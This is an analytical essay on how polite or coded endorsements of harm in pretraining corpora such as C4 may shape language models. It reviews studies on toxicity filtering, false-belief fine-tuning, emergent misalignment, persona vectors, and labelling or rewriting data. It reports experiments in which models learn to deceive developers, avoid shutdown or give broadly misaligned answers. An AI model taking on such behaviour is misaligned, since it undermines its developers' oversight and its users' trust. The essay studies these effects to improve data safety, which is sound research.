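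Language models could reduce the work by sorting a larger sample into suspicious and unsuspicious pages. Labellers would read a high proportion of the suspicious pages and a random selection of the rest, then weight the results by the size of each group. They would need to see the whole page and its URL, and to record whether the author agrees with any approval of harm on the page, whether that approval is stated or implied, and whether they are uncertain of their own judgement.

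C4 is a good corpus to audit first because Dodge and colleagues released three versions of it: all the English pages, the pages that passed every filter except the word list, and the final corpus. Auditing all three would show how the mechanical rules and the word list each affected implicit endorsement, without comparing samples from different crawls.

Developers could publish the results in the "data safety report card" that Maini and colleagues propose for every new corpus. The proposed card combines the distribution of harm scores with the frequency of harmful phrases in 14 categories. The phrase counts would miss most implicit endorsement, so the card would need a separate line for it, with the number of pages people had read.

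## What a model learns from polite or coded endorsement

How much the surviving pages matter depends on what a language model learns from them. It could learn at least four things, illustrated here using the example of the fire in the Vellish quarter.

| What the model might acquire | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a code | "Lantern night" refers to the fire | Ask what the phrase means |
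| A habit of producing such text | It continues a neutral sentence about the Vellish with praise for the fire | Count endorsements in its continuations |
| A claim, held as a belief | Only four people died | Check whether its other answers and its internal activations treat the claim as true |
| The character of the writer | It gives callous advice about money or illness | Ask questions that have nothing to do with the fire |

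A model can acquire one of these without the others. For example, it can learn what "lantern night" means without learning to praise the fire. A change of character would be the most serious result, because it would affect users who never mention the Vellish.

### Toxicity filtering and the recognition of implicit hate

GPT-3 could name almost half the dog whistles in a glossary, so models learn coded terms from their training data. But that test can't show which pages the model learned them from. To find out, researchers have to remove some of the text and retrain the model.

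Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, did this on a large scale for the time. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and the Pile, a collection of web pages, books, papers and other text. For some versions, they removed every document that Perspective API scored above a threshold. They then used Perspective to measure how often each model produced toxic text, and tested how well it identified toxic text in several datasets.

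| Training data | Data kept | Change in toxic generation | ToxiGen | Social Bias Frames | DynaHate (round 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, unfiltered | 100% | – | 90.8 | 90.7 | 84.1 |
| Pile, threshold 0.7 | 90.8% | −18.1% | 90.9 | 89.9 | 82.7 |
| Pile, threshold 0.3 | 60.1% | −31.1% | 89.9 | 88.4 | 81.3 |
| C4, unfiltered | 100% | – | 91.1 | 91.2 | 84.2 |
| C4, threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 82.8 |
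| C4, least toxic pages removed | 92.2% | +15.6% | 91.4 | 93.2 | 85.7 |

Filtering the Pile at a threshold of 0.7 reduced toxic generation by 18% but did not change the score on ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate. The filter may have removed blunt hate but kept implicit hate, from which the model still learned to recognise ToxiGen's statements. That would fit Perspective's high miss rate on the same dataset.

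Other explanations fit at least as well. Before testing each model, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned it, which means they trained the finished model further, on ToxiGen's small set of training examples. The models could have learned the task then, whatever the filter had removed. Even the strictest filter, which discarded 40% of the Pile, lowered the ToxiGen score by less than one point, so the test seems insensitive to pretraining data in general. However, fine-tuning doesn't erase every difference, since in another part of the study, models with outdated pretraining data stayed at a disadvantage after fine-tuning on current examples.

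A model could also learn about stereotypes from pages that criticise them, and a Perspective filter would keep many of those pages. Finally, a change of 0.1 may be chance. The same threshold on C4 lowered the ToxiGen score by 0.6, almost as much as the 0.7 drop on Social Bias Frames, which is full of profanity. To decide between these explanations, someone would need to count the implicit hate in the filtered corpus and test the models without fine-tuning them first.

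### The habit of producing endorsements

The fall in toxic generation is an average of three measures. Toxic continuations fell by 37% for prompts about gender, race and religion, but by only 6% and 10% for two sets of excerpts from web pages. All three measures depend on Perspective, which was also used to choose the text to remove. A model could have scored better while still producing polite endorsements as often as before.

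Quality filtering, by contrast, increased toxic generation, perhaps partly because the quality classifier favoured books, which contain more profanity and sexual content than the Pile's other sources. But removing the highest-quality text also increased toxic generation, and Longpre and colleagues could not explain both results with a single measure of quality.

In the later study *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) tried to measure implicit hate in a model's output directly. They gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, harmless openings from web pages, and about 4.2% of its continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective. They then applied DExperts, which steers each word choice towards a model trained on non-toxic comments and away from one trained on toxic comments. After that, no continuation of the web prompts scored above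 0.5, but 1.5% of the continuations of ToxiGen prompts did.

Surana and colleagues conclude that DExperts works less well against implicit hate. The gap is too small to support this, since Perspective wrongly flagged a similar share of harmless ToxiGen statements in the test of five moderation services. Perspective also missed most of the hateful statements, so it was a poor tool for finding any hate that DExperts had let through. People, or an LLM judge with suitable guidelines, would have to read the continuations to establish whether a model has learned to produce implicit hate.

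### Stating a claim and believing it

A model can repeat a claim without treating it as true. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) separated these two behaviors by teaching Qwen3.6-27B false outcomes for 12 news events whose real outcomes it knew. They made two sets of questions and answers for each event. For the "instructed" set, a prompt told a model to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. For the "immersive" set, the prompt described a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. The researchers deleted the prompts before fine-tuning, so Qwen saw only the questions and answers.

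Qwen stated the false outcomes after either kind of training. To find out whether it also believed them, the researchers used a probe on its internal activations that scores how true the model takes a statement to be:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) ÷ spread of scores on unrelated statements

A positive result means the model still treats the real outcome as truer than the false one. After immersive training, the result was negative for most events, so Qwen now treated the false outcome as truer in those cases.

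The historian's paragraph about the fire resembles the immersive set. It presents the lower death toll as established and draws conclusions from it, whereas a slogan such as "nobody died" gives the claim no context. Scholarly prose may therefore be better than blunt prose at changing a model's factual beliefs. This is only an inference, because both of the researchers' sets were short answers about news events. The researchers also did not test moral claims, such as that the fire was a "correction", and a probe for factual truth may not work on those.

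Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also asked each model unrelated questions that tend to reveal harmful attitudes. For 11 of the 12 events, the immersive set produced fewer misaligned answers than the instructed set. Among the instructed models, those that still believed the real outcome most strongly were the most misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions after the researchers excluded one exception, an event about Pluto. They suggest that the misalignment comes from asserting something the model represents as false. If so, persuasive text could corrupt a model's beliefs more, but its character less, than text the model disbelieves, and researchers who measured only beliefs or only character could misjudge the text's effect.

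### Pretraining on stories about AI

The best evidence that pretraining text can influence a model's later behavior concerns text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the material about AI systems. For one model, they removed most of that material with a keyword blocklist, which flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. Others received extra documents, about 1% of their training tokens, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and takes either the aligned or the misaligned option. Aligned here means doing what the developers and users legitimately want, and misaligned options included deceiving developers and avoiding shutdown.

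The researchers told each model that it was an AI and gave it a choice between two actions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The extra documents covered situations like those in the main set of questions but not those in a held-out set. The last column gives results on the main set after post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For those results, a prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

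| Training data | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI material removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned examples added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

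The aligned examples had the most reliable effect, which carried over to held-out questions and lasted through post-training. The effect of the misaligned examples depended on their timing. When they were spread throughout training, they raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the main questions and had no effect on the held-out ones. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did. Tice and colleagues, citing work by Li and colleagues on toxic data, suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Misaligned examples placed only in the last billion tokens had a much larger effect, which lasted through post-training.

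Some of the smaller differences may not reflect a change in conduct. Guessing would produce a score of 50%, and so would always choosing the first option, because the researchers presented every question in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one answer position, which would pull its score towards 50% and could account for part of the gap between 45% and 31%. The researchers also trained only one model on each mix of data. But guessing can't explain the 74% score or the scores below 10%.

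The documents, which include invented news reports, research papers and science fiction, depict more than they endorse. They explain why the AI rejected the alternative, but explaining why an AI lied to its developers need not present the lie as good. The blocklist also removed warnings about AI, as well as a report on a public discussion of military ethics. If the blocklist's effect is real, depiction and criticism can also move a model in the wrong direction, and removing only endorsements would leave that influence in place.

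The study provides less evidence that a model adopts a writer's character. The test questions told the model that it was an AI, and the documents described what AIs do, so a model could do badly just by predicting that it would act like the AIs it had read about. A column that welcomes deaths among homeless people doesn't describe an AI for the model to imitate. The effect also seems to depend on how closely the documents match the questions. Stories with kind AI companions, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, were much less effective than documents about the tested situations, and the aligned documents barely changed general personality scores.

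### Harmful advice in clean language

A model's character changes more clearly in fine-tuning experiments. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

Code is very different from web prose, but Turner and colleagues soon produced the same effect with ordinary sentences. They fine-tuned models on harmless questions with subtly harmful answers about medicine, investment or extreme sports. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a 14-billion-parameter model could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on these three datasets, all of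 them became misaligned, including those pretrained on aligned examples. The one trained on risky financial advice recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

Like the sales manual for bereaved homeowners, this advice recommends a harmful course in a helpful tone. It doesn't always endorse harm, because an answer can recommend a dangerous dose while presenting it as safe. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that Llama Guard and GPT-4o flagged between 76% and 99% of the bad medical and financial datasets, although a word list would catch little in them.

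Wang and colleagues came closest to comparing blunt and subtle versions. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail. Models trained on the subtly wrong answers became slightly more misaligned on average than models trained on the obviously wrong ones.

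That small difference could come from the scoring. Models trained on the obvious answers more often gave absurd or satirical replies, which the researchers counted as incoherent and replaced with new samples. The two sets also differ in what they recommend, not just in how they sound. Still, the result does not support the idea that subtle wording makes harmful advice safe to train on.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made normal GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. They propose that models learn many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice makes a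 model act like a character who would give it.

Obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, whereas subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement, which responds to stories that play down something serious. Models trained on the subtle advice were also less likely to recommend illegal acts. So polite text might teach a model a different character than blunt text would, and a test for open malice alone could miss it.

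### Which examples do the damage

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether the most harmful-looking examples cause the most misalignment. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. They then estimated each example's influence by how closely the change it makes to the model's weights matches one that would produce more misaligned answers. Finally, they retrained the model without some of the examples.

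| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random selection | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

In another test, WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and answers, separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, but its scores were much worse at predicting which bad advice influenced the model most. A page's apparent harmfulness may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on a model, even when the classifier correctly labels the page harmful. But influence scores are hard to use for screening, because a developer has to produce a misaligned model before calculating them. The most influential examples also differed between models.

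Training on 5% of the examples, about 300 pieces of advice, produced roughly as much misalignment as training on the whole set, although the result ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which examples the researchers chose. These runs used only bad advice. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad health advice with good, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the data was bad, and the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% was bad.

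Language models wrote most of these datasets, so hidden patterns in machine-written text might be causing the misalignment. To test this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from the Stack Exchange network. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, so bad text doesn't have to be machine-written to have this effect. The most upvoted answers also caused some misalignment, which suggests that part of the effect comes from fine-tuning weakening earlier safety training.

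They also found that misalignment generally increased as a model learned its narrow dataset more thoroughly. A model's answers still somewhat resembled those of the original pretrained model, with an average correlation of about 0.3 across questions in the two larger test sets. This is weak evidence that tendencies from pretraining can resurface, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation.

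### Harmless facts that add up to a character

Training examples can change a model's character even when each one is harmless. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified him, but the model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. Paulo and colleagues describe a related result in which models trained on facts from a particular century then reasoned as if they were living in it.

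No filter that judges examples one at a time could be expected to catch such a set. A comparable case in web text might be the identifying dog whistle, which shows what group an author belongs to without endorsing anything. A model that read many pages by people who say "lantern night" could learn to associate the phrase with their other opinions. However, the 90 facts all described one person, in answers the model learned to give as its own, while a corpus mixes the opinions of millions of authors.

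Context can also change what a model learns from acceptable text. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models gave unsafe and discriminatory answers after being fine-tuned on data that was appropriate in its original setting. It warns that screening samples individually may not be enough.

### Persona vectors as a screening tool

If judges pass a text that changes a model's character, the model's own activations might reveal the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, describes a technique called persona vectors, which works in three steps:

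1. Choose a trait, such as callousness, and have a model answer questions once while showing the trait and once while avoiding it.
2. Subtract the average activations of the second group of answers from those of the first. The result, v, is the persona vector.
3. Run each training sample through the model and measure how much further its activations lie in the direction of v than the model's normal ones do.

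In symbols, the score for a sample is:

score = (sample's activations − model's normal activations) · v ÷ length of v

A high score means that training on the sample would probably push the model towards the trait. According to the book, these scores can catch samples that filters based on language models miss.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues confirmed part of this with their false news events. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets and GPT-4o at most 1.2%, because the text contained nothing harmful. Persona vectors gave the datasets higher scores for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness than they gave matching datasets of true answers. But the instructed and immersive sets scored about the same even though they misaligned the model to different degrees, so the vectors detected that the text was false but not how much it would misalign the model.

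None of these studies tested persona vectors on implicit endorsement. A vector for approval of cruelty might pick up the columnist's remark about the frost, but it might also pick up a novel or a recovery memoir that quotes similar thoughts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues could subtract the score of a matching true dataset, but a web page has no such counterpart. A vector also covers only traits that someone thought of in advance. Persona vectors may be most useful for choosing, from the pages that judges have passed, a small number for people to read.

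Stronger models cannot yet reliably predict the damage when asked directly. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether fine-tuning on a given dataset would make a model more deceptive, more sycophantic or worse in other ways. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were right about half the time on a balanced test, no better than guessing. A system that combined a model's detailed reading of the dataset with past results did considerably better, with an AUC of 80%. Removing the samples it flagged from a real collection of chats usually improved multiple-choice results, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

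### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments probably exaggerate the effect of scattered web pages, because most of the experiments train only on bad examples. The middle estimate for C4 was that 0.13% of pages implicitly endorse hate or violence, and many other pages in the corpus condemn them.

Another difference is that fine-tuning on bad advice trains the model to give that advice as the assistant, whereas pretraining on a column teaches it how one kind of columnist writes. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) provides some evidence that this matters. In its experiments, researchers trained models to misbehave while playing a particular character, such as a playful mentor. When they first made the character respond more like the model's normal assistant, the misbehaviour spread more widely outside the role in all nine conditions. A bigoted columnist is very unlike a normal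 assistant, so what the model learns from him may mostly stay limited to similar columns.

Within the assistant's role, bad behaviour spreads fairly predictably from one field to others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the rate of unsafe answers in the field a model was trained on predicts the rate in other fields, and that this relationship follows roughly the same curve for five models. We can't tell from this whether training on web text would start the spread.

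Later training also removes some of the effect. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o to almost normal with 120 examples of secure code. But such repairs may be incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on insecure code and then on harmless conversations did well on standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt described their task as coding. A model trained on polite endorsements might behave well in ordinary chat but still praise a massacre when asked for a scholarly essay. Developers would need to test for this with requests in the same register.

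Two features of modern pretraining could make endorsements more influential than their share of pages suggests. Developers often save their best-written text for the end of pretraining, when the documents in Tice and colleagues' study had the largest effect. They also repeat high-scoring pages, as Olmo 3's developers did, so a well-written endorsement could appear several times then.

### An experiment with matched registers

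None of these studies isolates the effect of politeness. The obviously wrong and subtly wrong advice also differ in content, and the two versions of the false news events also differ in how much of a story they tell. Isolating it would require training models on matched corpora that make the same endorsements, one in blunt words and the other in polite words.

The Vellish would be useful here, because a model can't have read about an invented people anywhere else. Researchers could write several thousand documents about the fire and similar invented events, each in three versions of equal length:

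- **Blunt:** the author says that the victims deserved it.
- **Polite:** the author conveys the same approval through euphemism, irony or scholarly prose.
- **Control:** the author reports the event without approving of it.

Labellers would check that the blunt and polite versions express the same degree of approval for the same harm. The researchers would then add each version to a separate copy of the same corpus, train several models on each copy, and train others on the corpus alone. Repeated runs would let them estimate how much the results vary by chance, which Tice and colleagues couldn't do with one run per condition.

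The tests would cover all four things a model might acquire. Researchers would ask the model what the codes mean without fine-tuning it first, and have people rather than Perspective judge its continuations. They would use probes to check which claims about the fire it believes, and unrelated questions to check its character, before and after post-training. Some of the questions should be about real minorities, to see whether contempt for the Vellish spreads to them.

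| Result | What it would mean for filtering |
|---|---|
| Blunt text does more damage than polite text | Filters that rely on vocabulary remove the worst of the problem |
| Polite text does as much damage or more | Those filters leave a serious part of it in the corpus |
| The control does as much damage as either | Approval is not the cause, so removing endorsements won't help |
| No version changes the model | The share of such text is too small to matter, or the tests are too weak |

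The hardest part would be matching the versions. A small model may not recognise irony at all, and the polite text would then seem harmless only for that reason. The test of what the codes mean would help to detect this, as would repeating the experiment with a larger model. A corpus with 1% endorsements would show whether an effect is possible, but one with about 0.1% would be closer to the estimate for C4.

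Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models from scratch at about $35,000, so three runs of each of the four corpora would cost about $420,000. A cheaper version would start from one finished model and train it further on a billion tokens that include the documents, less than 0.2% of the original training. Text added at that stage has an unusually strong effect, so a positive result would need to be confirmed with at least one full run.

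## Whether to remove, label, rewrite or keep such text

A developer who finds the historian's defence of the riverside fire in a corpus can remove the page, label it, rewrite it or keep it unchanged. Nobody has compared these four policies on polite endorsement, so the evidence comes from experiments on more explicit text or on whole subjects such as medicine.

### Removing it

The best argument for removal is that a model can't learn from text it isn't trained on, while anything it learns in pretraining is hard to remove later. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They used a small classifier to find medical tokens in the training text and hid those tokens from the models. The largest model then predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained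 with one 7,000th of the computation. Its scores in subjects unrelated to medicine and biology did not suffer. Dropping whole documents was less effective, with results on medical text matching an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the computation.

Approval of harm, though, doesn't have its own vocabulary as medicine does. Rathi and Radford point out that when toxic text is removed from training data, the same words remain in other contexts. Without the historian's paragraph, the data would still contain "fire" and "correction" thousands of times. Hiding individual tokens would also be difficult, because the approval comes from the paragraph as a whole.

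Better scorers are fairly cheap to run. By a common approximation, a model uses two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads and six for each token it trains on. The prices below assume a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Task, for a trillion tokens | Operations | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a 137-million-parameter classifier | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | $400 |
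| Score with a 7-billion-parameter judge | 1.4 × 10²² | $19,000 |
| Score with a 70-billion-parameter judge | 1.4 × 10²³ | $190,000 |
| Train a 7-billion-parameter model | 4.2 × 10²² | $58,000 |

A judge that reasons before answering costs more to run. C4 pages average about 430 tokens, so 200 tokens of reasoning per page would increase the number of operations by nearly half, and models generate tokens less efficiently than they process input. A developer could save money by having the small classifier choose which pages the judge reads, but the judge would never read the politely worded pages that the classifier let through.

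Scorers also drop harmless pages, which is a more serious problem. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for dangerous biology that caught 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flagged was dangerous. Using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data.

Suppose a judge catches 70% of the 460,000 pages that endorse harm in the middle estimate for C4, and wrongly flags 1% of the other pages. Removing everything it flags would delete about 320,000 endorsements and 3.6 million harmless pages. Losing a random 1% of a corpus hardly matters. But if the mistakes all fell on pages that discuss hate or violence without promoting it, the filter would remove more than a third of that material.

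Removing too much may make a model less safe. Maini and colleagues trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on unfiltered data and another only on pages with a harm score of 0. They gave both models safety training, then fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The model trained on unfiltered data then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model trained on filtered data complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues think the second model was trained on too little unsafe text to learn how to respond to it.

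This is weak evidence against removing endorsements alone. A page could lose its score of 0 for mild swearing or a passing mention of politics, so the experiment removed far more than endorsement. It also measured compliance with requests rather than endorsement directly, though some requests in such tests ask for an endorsement, such as a blog post in favour of killing everyone over fifty.

### Keeping it

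Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a model needs toxic text in its training data to form a clear concept of toxicity, which developers can then suppress. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan's politics board, up to 25%. They then tried to make each version less toxic using methods that included steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. The table gives the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models' responses to ToxiGen prompts.

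| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. With medium steering, it predicted text about as well as the strongly steered C4 model and was less toxic (8.2 versus 19.8). When more than 10% of the training data came from 4chan, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the C4 model's.

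A little evidence suggests that the benefit extends to implicit hate. Probes on the activations of the model trained with 25% 4chan data were, on average, about one percentage point better at recognising toxic ToxiGen statements. So blunt forum text may help a model recognise some hate that contains no slurs.

The experiment is a poor guide to polite text for other reasons too. Perspective API scored the output, so a switch from insults to courteous contempt could have looked like an improvement. The supposedly clean corpus, C4, also contains polite endorsements of harm. Every version of the model trained on them, so the experiment didn't test what would happen without them.

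The amounts also differ greatly. Li and colleagues suggest that a concept becomes easier to separate from others as its examples become more common. If polite endorsement makes up about 0.1% of a corpus, keeping it may not be enough for the model to form a separate concept of it. The model might represent it together with scholarly prose in general, and steering away from the endorsement would then also damage the model's scholarly prose.

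Another argument for keeping everything is that large models tolerate bad data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on small samples of Common Crawl with and without standard filters. With enough training, models of at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text. These models even benefited from extra pages whose words were in random order. The researchers estimate that a full pool of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the largest training runs they know of.

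They measured how well the models predicted text and answered test questions, but not what the models' outputs endorsed. They also expect lasting damage from one kind of bad data, pages that look normal but give wrong answers, such as that Copenhagen is the capital of France. The historian's paragraph is similar because it reads like ordinary scholarship but treats a massacre as a remedy.

Mohri and colleagues consider such pages rare. In the four academic subjects they checked, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. That may be true of astronomy but not of an obscure massacre, because the most detailed page online about the massacre could defend it.

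### Labelling it

Labelling lets a model learn from a page while marking the page as something not to imitate. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested an early version called conditional training on a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It has four steps:

1. The toxicity classifier Detoxify scores each sentence in the corpus.
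2. A program puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence, depending on its score.
3. The model trains on all the sentences, with their markers.
4. When the finished model is in use, each text begins with the "good" marker, so the model continues with the kind of sentence that followed it in training.

The average toxicity of the model's output, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model's general abilities barely changed. Conditional training reduced toxicity more than filtering did. It also worked better when used throughout pretraining than as a final stage of fine-tuning.

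Maini and colleagues insert a single marker at random points in passages flagged as unsafe, so that it makes up about 5% of their length. As the trained model generates text, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely, by the model's own predictions, to be followed by the marker. This method, combined with rewritten pages, cut compliance with harmful requests to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the marker only during fine-tuning.

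In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the marker and the rewritten pages at the beginning, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. Until then, each model trained only on safe pages.

The best time to start depended on how the model later generated text. If the search procedure used the marker, starting at the beginning of training was best. With ordinary generation, starting 20% or 60% of the way through produced the safest models before fine-tuning, and training only on safe pages produced the least safe ones. Models that started earlier also trained on more of the new material, which makes the effect of timing hard to isolate. But safety did not rise steadily with the amount of new material, so timing probably matters too.

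The evidence for starting early is clearer in experiments on removing a subject. According to *DETER* (2026), a study of how to make models resist retraining on a forbidden subject, Rathi and Radford found that starting later weakened the suppression of medical knowledge.

Labels can also save computation. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a judge grade documents for quality and put the grade at the start of each one. Their models reached the same scores in maths and code with up to 2.8 times less computation, including the computation used for grading. However, the judge graded style, expertise, educational value, factual density and efficiency, so it might well give the historian's paragraph a high grade, as a quality filter might. A user who asked such a model for high-quality text would then be asking for more text like that paragraph.

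### Rewriting it

Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful pages instead of discarding them. For pages with a harm score of 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a lesson on the same subject in a format such as a textbook chapter, a podcast or a conversation between a parent and child. For pages that scored 4 or 5, a model wrote a dialogue in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses and explains why. Llama then turned those dialogues into articles about ethics.

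The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests as the researchers added each kind of text, again after fine-tuning on maths.

| Training data | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and lessons | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with articles about ethics | 20.0% |

Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little. But the refusals resemble the behaviour that scores well on the test, so some of the improvement may come from training the model to refuse. A comparison with refusals written from scratch would show whether starting from harmful web pages helps.

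Rewriting can also lose facts. One published example rewrites a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The page documents the crime without approving of it. In the published part of the rewrite, a child asks about a picture "from a long time ago" and a parent explains that lynchings were connected to racism. This excerpt doesn't mention Duluth, 1920 or the number of victims.

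For polite endorsement, a good rewrite could be more useful than removal. It could turn the historian's paragraph into a lesson explaining that "correction" refers to killing eleven people and that the burial records may be incomplete. A poor rewrite could keep the approval in simpler words, since several of the prompts require the model to retain a page's core ideas, and the core idea here is that the fire was a remedy.

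### The pages that a scorer misses

Labelling and rewriting both depend on a scorer to find the pages. If the scorer misses polite endorsements, the model trains on them as clean text. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 blunt endorsements and 1,000 polite ones, and the scorer catches 79% of the blunt and 25% of the polite, which were Perspective's rates on Civil Comments and ToxiGen respectively. It would miss 210 blunt endorsements and 750 polite ones.

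| | Blunt | Polite | Polite share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 790 | 250 | 24% |
| Passed | 210 | 750 | 78% |

The marker could come to mean "rude" instead of "approves of harm". A model that avoids the marker would then avoid blunt endorsements but might produce polite ones instead. Korbak and colleagues could not have detected this, because they used Detoxify both to label their training data and to grade the results. It would miss the same kinds of sentences in the model's output that it missed in the corpus.

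Removing the flagged pages would also leave the same 750 polite endorsements in the training data as clean text. Labelling at least gives the model 250 marked examples of polite endorsement, from which it might learn to recognise the others.

Some evidence suggests that models can make up for missing labels. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove what the models learned from the Spanish ones. Their method confines what a model learns from labelled text to a few of its parameters, which they set to zero after training. Unlabelled text can change any parameter, but when they left some of the Spanish unlabelled, it still mostly changed the parameters set aside for Spanish. Simple filtering, by contrast, became much less effective after missing only a few Spanish stories.

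Spanish is easy to tell from English, though, and the researchers chose the unlabelled stories at random. A scorer instead misses mostly polite pages, which resemble the ordinary prose around them. Shilov and colleagues also got good results removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, using a classifier that made real mistakes, but biology is again a subject and not an attitude.

A better scorer would reduce the problem directly. Maini and colleagues tested several scorers against GPT-4o mini's harm scores. Of the pages that GPT-4o mini scored 1 or higher, a profanity checker caught 3%, Llama Guard caught 10%, and the pair of models they chose caught 95%. The pair caught 75% of pages scored 3 or higher. But the comparison used GPT-4o mini's scores as the ground truth, so a page with an endorsement that GPT-4o mini failed to recognise would count as safe.

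Maini and colleagues have released their model, so anyone could test what it has learned to associate with the marker. They could give it blunt and polite versions of the same endorsement and compare the probability it assigns to the marker after each. If the probability is high only after the blunt version, the model has learned the scorer's failure to recognize polite endorsements.

### The objection about viewpoint

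A scorer for implied meaning needs someone to decide what authors meant, and people disagree about that, as in the dispute over "sex-based rights". Critics can reasonably fear that it will misjudge political dissent, dialect and minority speech. Even C4's word list, which didn't interpret anything, removed text in African American English at several times the rate of text in White-aligned English.

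The scoring prompt that Maini and colleagues published gives this objection some support. It assigns 2 points out of 5 to brief, indirect mentions of political or religious beliefs. Its worked example gives 4 points to someone who wants to overthrow the government because it is corrupt, on the grounds that this is illegal. The speaker could be a violent extremist or a democrat living under a dictatorship, and the prompt does not tell the scorer to consider which. Under the rewriting scheme, a page with that score becomes a dialogue in which an assistant refuses a request.

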